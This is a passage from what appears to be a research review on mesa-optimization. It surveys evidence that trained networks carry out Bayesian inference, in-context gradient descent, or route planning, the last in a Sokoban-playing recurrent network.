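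However, competent failure doesn't require search. A policy that follows a simple rule, turning towards anything red, would reach the same object. An observer could say its objective is to "reach red things", but Hubinger and colleagues note that we can assign an objective to any behaviour, even a bottle cap's. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Demski's mesa-controllers are a reason to think search isn't necessary.

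Search would make the most difference when the familiar way of reaching the wrong target stops working. If a wall blocks the direct path to the red object, a policy that only turns towards red gets stuck, while one that compares plans can find a way around, perhaps by an action that training never rewarded. Blocking the path is therefore a more informative test than moving the object, unless training included similar walls, in which case the policy could have learned a rule for detours.

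## What do adaptive networks compute inside?

Some problems are small enough that researchers can calculate the best possible way to adapt, then check whether a trained network works the same way. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) did this for 14 tasks. In ten of them, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The hidden parameters stayed the same throughout each 20-step episode, and the network had to infer them using an LSTM, the type of recurrent memory also used in the controller for OpenAI's robot hand.

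The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of an ideal Bayesian agent, and the networks lost no more reward than that agent on the slot machines. Networks that started from different random weights all converged on this behaviour, as expected from Ortega and colleagues' argument. But systems that behave alike can still compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with the ideal agent's.

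### Can a network and an ideal agent simulate each other?

Both agents are state machines. At each step, a state machine combines its current state with a new input to produce an output and a new state. The ideal coin predictor's state is just two counts, heads and tails, while the network's is the contents of its LSTM. Machine A simulates machine B if there is a translation φ from B's states to A's states that meets two conditions:

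- Translating a state and then taking a step leads to the same place as taking the step and then translating.
- B in any state and A in the translated state give the same output for the same input.

Mikulik and colleagues tested this approximately. They fed both agents the same inputs and trained a small separate network to act as φ. Then they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs differed. They repeated the test in the other direction.

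The ideal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the ideal agent accurately. This is probably because the networks can remember the order of events, which the ideal agent ignores. After heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads, the ideal agent is in the same state, with two heads and one tail. The LSTM may be in two different states, because training rewards it for keeping the information it needs but not for discarding the rest. No φ can translate the ideal agent's single state into both of the LSTM's states.

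The successful direction is also a weaker test than it seems, because even a network with random weights tends to enter a different state after each different history, and a flexible φ can recover the counts from that state. In the slot machine tasks, φ often recovered the ideal agent's state about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. Training also made the outputs match, but the comparison of behaviour had already shown that.

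The experiment still supports reading these networks as inference machines that keep the statistics an ideal learner needs and respond to them as that learner would. The probes of OpenAI's hand and RAPTOR established less, since a probe shows only that some information is present. The experiment isn't evidence that the networks search, because even the ideal slot machine player doesn't search when it acts. It keeps a tally for each machine, looks up a score calculated in advance (the Gittins index), and plays the machine with the higher score.

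*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) extends the result to other architectures. It reports that sequence models can carry out exact Bayesian inference in controlled tests if their architecture supports the operations a task needs. These include accumulating evidence, retrieving a hypothesis by its content, and carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes. A policy needs the last of these to allow for sudden motor failures.

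### Choices that look planned

Wang and colleagues looked for planning with a two-step task in which choosing left or right led to that choice's usual room 75% of the time. One room gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and only which room was better changed between episodes.

The standard analysis looks at when the agent repeats its last choice and compares this with what a simple learner and a planner would do.

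| Last attempt | Simple learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Unusual room, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual room, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Unusual room, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

The trained network followed the planner's pattern, but Wang and colleagues suspected that it was not planning. The layout never changed, so training could build a fixed rule into the weights.

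Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown in simulation how easily this happens, using two agents that never plan. The first treats the last room and its result as a cue, and learns by trial and error which choice brings the most reward after each cue. The second estimates which room is currently better and uses a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice. Both looked like planners and earned more reward than simple learners, so training an agent for reward encourages such strategies. The second agent combines inference with a fixed rule, much as the quadruped with rapid motor adaptation does.

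In a simplified version of the task, a flaw in the analysis made even the simple learner appear to plan. When the agent has made the right choice, a usual transition tends to bring a reward and an unusual one tends not to. A planner repeats its choice in both cases. The simple learner does too, but only because it strongly preferred the right choice before the attempt began. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a corrected analysis removes this error, but the two agents described above still appear to plan under it.

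Animal researchers have a stronger test, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press two levers for two different foods, then make one food unattractive by pairing it with illness somewhere else. They then return the animal to the levers but give it no food. An animal that considers the results of its actions avoids the lever for the devalued food, while one acting from habit presses both. A similar test for the network would swap the routes to the two rooms, let it observe the swap without any rewards, and see whether its next choice changed.

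### A map built from memories

Since behaviour can't settle the question, *From Memories to Maps* looked inside an adaptive three-layer transformer trained by decision pretraining. The network navigated open five-by-five grids and mazes shaped like branching trees. Each location appeared as a list of ten random numbers, with new lists in every environment, so the network had to infer from its record of exploration which locations were adjacent.

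On the grid, the network performed close to the maximum once the record contained a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route to the goal, the network still took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. This route often passed through squares the network had never seen.

The researchers then tested whether the network was planning. Whether a planner works forwards from its position or backwards from the goal, it has to retrieve the steps in between when it decides. The researchers measured how strongly each memory influenced the network's choice. Memories near the current location and near the goal influenced it, while those in between had little or no effect. When the researchers blocked access to the intermediate memories at the moment of decision, the network still chose correctly.

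The network's actual method depended on the environment. On the grid, it arranged the locations into a map, calculated the direction from its position to the goal, and moved that way. Linear probes could read both the position and the direction from the second layer. The network could therefore take shortcuts without comparing routes. But a wall between the agent and the goal would probably defeat a policy that only follows the direction to the goal.

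Direction doesn't help in the tree maze, which had 127 locations. The best move from all but six of them is to go back towards the root. The other six lie on the route from the root to the goal, where the agent has to turn left or right. As the transformer processed its memories, it linked the steps along this route and marked the memories of them. To act, it looked up its memories of the current location. If they were marked, it took the turn they indicated, and otherwise it went back towards the root. Restricting the last layer to memories of the current location didn't change the transformer's choices, but also excluding the marked memories made them worse.

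The study concludes that the network used neither standard value learning nor path planning. The case against value learning is convincing for the tree maze, where probes could read a location's value only within two or three steps of the goal, too short a distance to guide the agent through the maze. The case against planning is narrower, because the network did link steps back from a goal, as a planner would, but did so before the decision and stored the result. This process still falls short of internal optimization, because a tree has only one direct route between two places, so the network had no alternatives to compare.

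### Gradient descent in the forward pass

A network trained for amortized inference, like the quadruped's adaptation module, might still have learned to run its own optimization, and attention makes this surprisingly easy.

Take the scalar system and suppose the policy has recorded several pushes uᵢ and the distances dᵢ that each one moved the system, so that dᵢ = b·uᵢ. To estimate b by gradient descent, start with a guess w = 0 and take one step that reduces the average squared error. With step size η, the new guess is

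w = (η/N)·Σ dᵢ·uᵢ

and the predicted movement for a new push u is

w·u = (η/N)·Σ dᵢ·(uᵢ·u)

An attention layer can calculate the right-hand side without computing w. It takes the dot product uᵢ·u of each recorded push with the new one, then adds up the recorded movements weighted by these products.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attention layer can reproduce one gradient step exactly in problems with many inputs. They used linear attention, which leaves out the step that standard transformers use to normalize the weights. Then they trained such layers on random regression problems, most of them with ten inputs and ten examples, and found that training arrived at the weights in their proof, apart from differences of scale that don't affect the result.

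The trained layer also matched gradient descent on inputs of a different size from those in training. This match is much better evidence of a shared method than agreement on correct answers, because a single gradient step makes distinctive errors when the input size changes. For example, with pushes of 1 and 2 and η = 0.4, one step finds the correct b, whatever b is. With pushes of 2 and 4, the same step gives four times the correct value, whereas a method that solved the equations exactly would be right both times.

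Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they had also learned to correct for how steeply the error changes in different directions. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Their next study moved closer to adaptive control. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next state of systems whose dynamics differed from one sequence to the next. In the simplest case, the next state is a fixed matrix times the present one, and the network isn't told the matrix. They proposed that the transformer fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far, using gradient information to reduce

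L(Φ) = ½·Σ ‖s(i+1) − Φ·s(i)‖²

Conventional system identification minimizes essentially this objective. If the proposal is right, a network trained to amortize inference can end up running an optimization each time it is used.

The theory predicts that early layers should pair each state with the one before it, since the error compares consecutive states. Probes confirmed this, recovering the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output. However, almost any method of estimating the dynamics needs such pairs, so this finding alone doesn't show that the network uses gradient descent.

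Later work has narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training produces one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general the trained transformer does not perform plain gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that many of the theoretical results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple supervised tasks, but lists which other objectives transformers can optimize this way as a key unknown.

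Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can both explain the same network's behavior. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, the Bayesian estimate also minimizes squared error plus a small penalty, so enough gradient steps will reach it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones come closer because they can take more steps. Mikulik and colleagues' networks could therefore match an ideal agent whether they calculated the Bayesian answer from a formula or approached it gradually.

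None of this amounts to internal optimization of actions, because these transformers only made predictions and the quantity they reduced was prediction error.

### A network that plans its pushes

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. The main version has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Each layer's recurrent state has 32 channels, each laid out like the board with one number per square.

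Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this state. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" also a possible answer. The probes did far better when given the network's state than when given the board itself, so the network had computed something about its future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the layout.

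Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle.

To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 400 levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's state along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar strength using random patterns.

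| Layer edited | Player's route: probe pattern (%) | Player's route: random pattern (%) | Box's route: probe pattern (%) | Box's route: random pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The handmade levels were simple, but Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on difficult standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases. Edits that would have trapped the box tended to fail. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. If they stopped editing, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

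### Time to think

The DRC updates its recurrent state even when nothing on the board changes, so researchers can give it extra time by making it wait. Six idle steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. During the wait, the plan decoded with probes became longer and more accurate. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network tended to place its first box in those levels about four steps too early, before its plan extended far enough to cover the consequences.

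The network also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a loop before touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The accuracy score of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these loops, compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait six steps before acting, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. A policy that only reacts to the board would not benefit from a delay, so this is good evidence that the network was computing something during the loops.

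But a plan can improve without a search among competing plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not carry out such a search. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the weights and found that they could read the plan without probes. Many of the 96 channels in the recurrent state stand for a direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 channels that carry routes, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%,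 compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the route channels.

The network builds its routes as follows:

1. Filters detect the boxes, the targets and the player, and activate the first few squares of possible routes.
2. Small filters called plan extension kernels spread this activity from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
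3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels carry these back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow in its place.
4. If two routes require different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active.

In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds competing routes at the same time, but it seems to choose between them locally rather than by scoring each complete plan. That would explain why the earlier search for stored values failed.

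Making the kernels 1.4 times stronger helped the network sustain longer routes. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level. Four other networks, trained from different starting weights, had the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer that acts towards a goal, not merely one that fits a prediction. It has most of the required parts. The network generates alternative routes, its kernels contain part of a model of what a push does, and routes that reach a target persist while blocked ones don't. The case is weakest on the requirement that the network explicitly represent its objective. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the route channels don't record the length of a route. Short routes usually win because they grow to a target sooner, not because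 the network compares lengths. Rejecting the DRC for this reason seems too strict, although the 2019 definition could be read that way. Alternatives still compete inside the network according to whether they lead to the goal, and the winner determines what the network does.

### Visible walls and hidden rules

The DRC's planning doesn't show that adaptive policies plan, because Sokoban has no hidden parameters for the network to adapt to. The whole board is visible, and a push moves a box by one square in every level.

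Bush and colleagues found examples of the DRC revising its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. But walls are part of the board that the network observes, so this resembles the robot's response to a shove, where the state changes and the dynamics stay the same. A change comparable to the crate would alter the result of a push without altering the network's observations.

Studies of adaptive networks have tended to leave out planning. Mikulik and colleagues' tasks have hidden parameters, but choosing between two slot machines never requires working out a sequence of moves. *From Memories to Maps* comes closer to combining adaptation with planning, although its grid had the same layout in every environment and only the appearance of the squares and the position of the reward varied.

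The gap matters because the DRC's model of a push is in its weights, which stay frozen. Suppose that in half of all levels, boxes slid two squares with each push, and the network could discover this only by pushing one. The plan extension kernels would produce the same routes in both kinds of level unless something in the recurrent state changed their effect. Training might produce two sets of route channels, with the network's estimate of the rule determining which set controlled the player. It might also produce a network that made a test push and then followed learned habits for that kind of level, without planning.

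Researchers could distinguish these outcomes by reading the planned routes just before and after the first push. If the network plans using its internal representation of the rule, observing one box slide should change the planned routes for boxes it hasn't yet touched. Editing that representation directly, without any box sliding, should change the routes in the same way.
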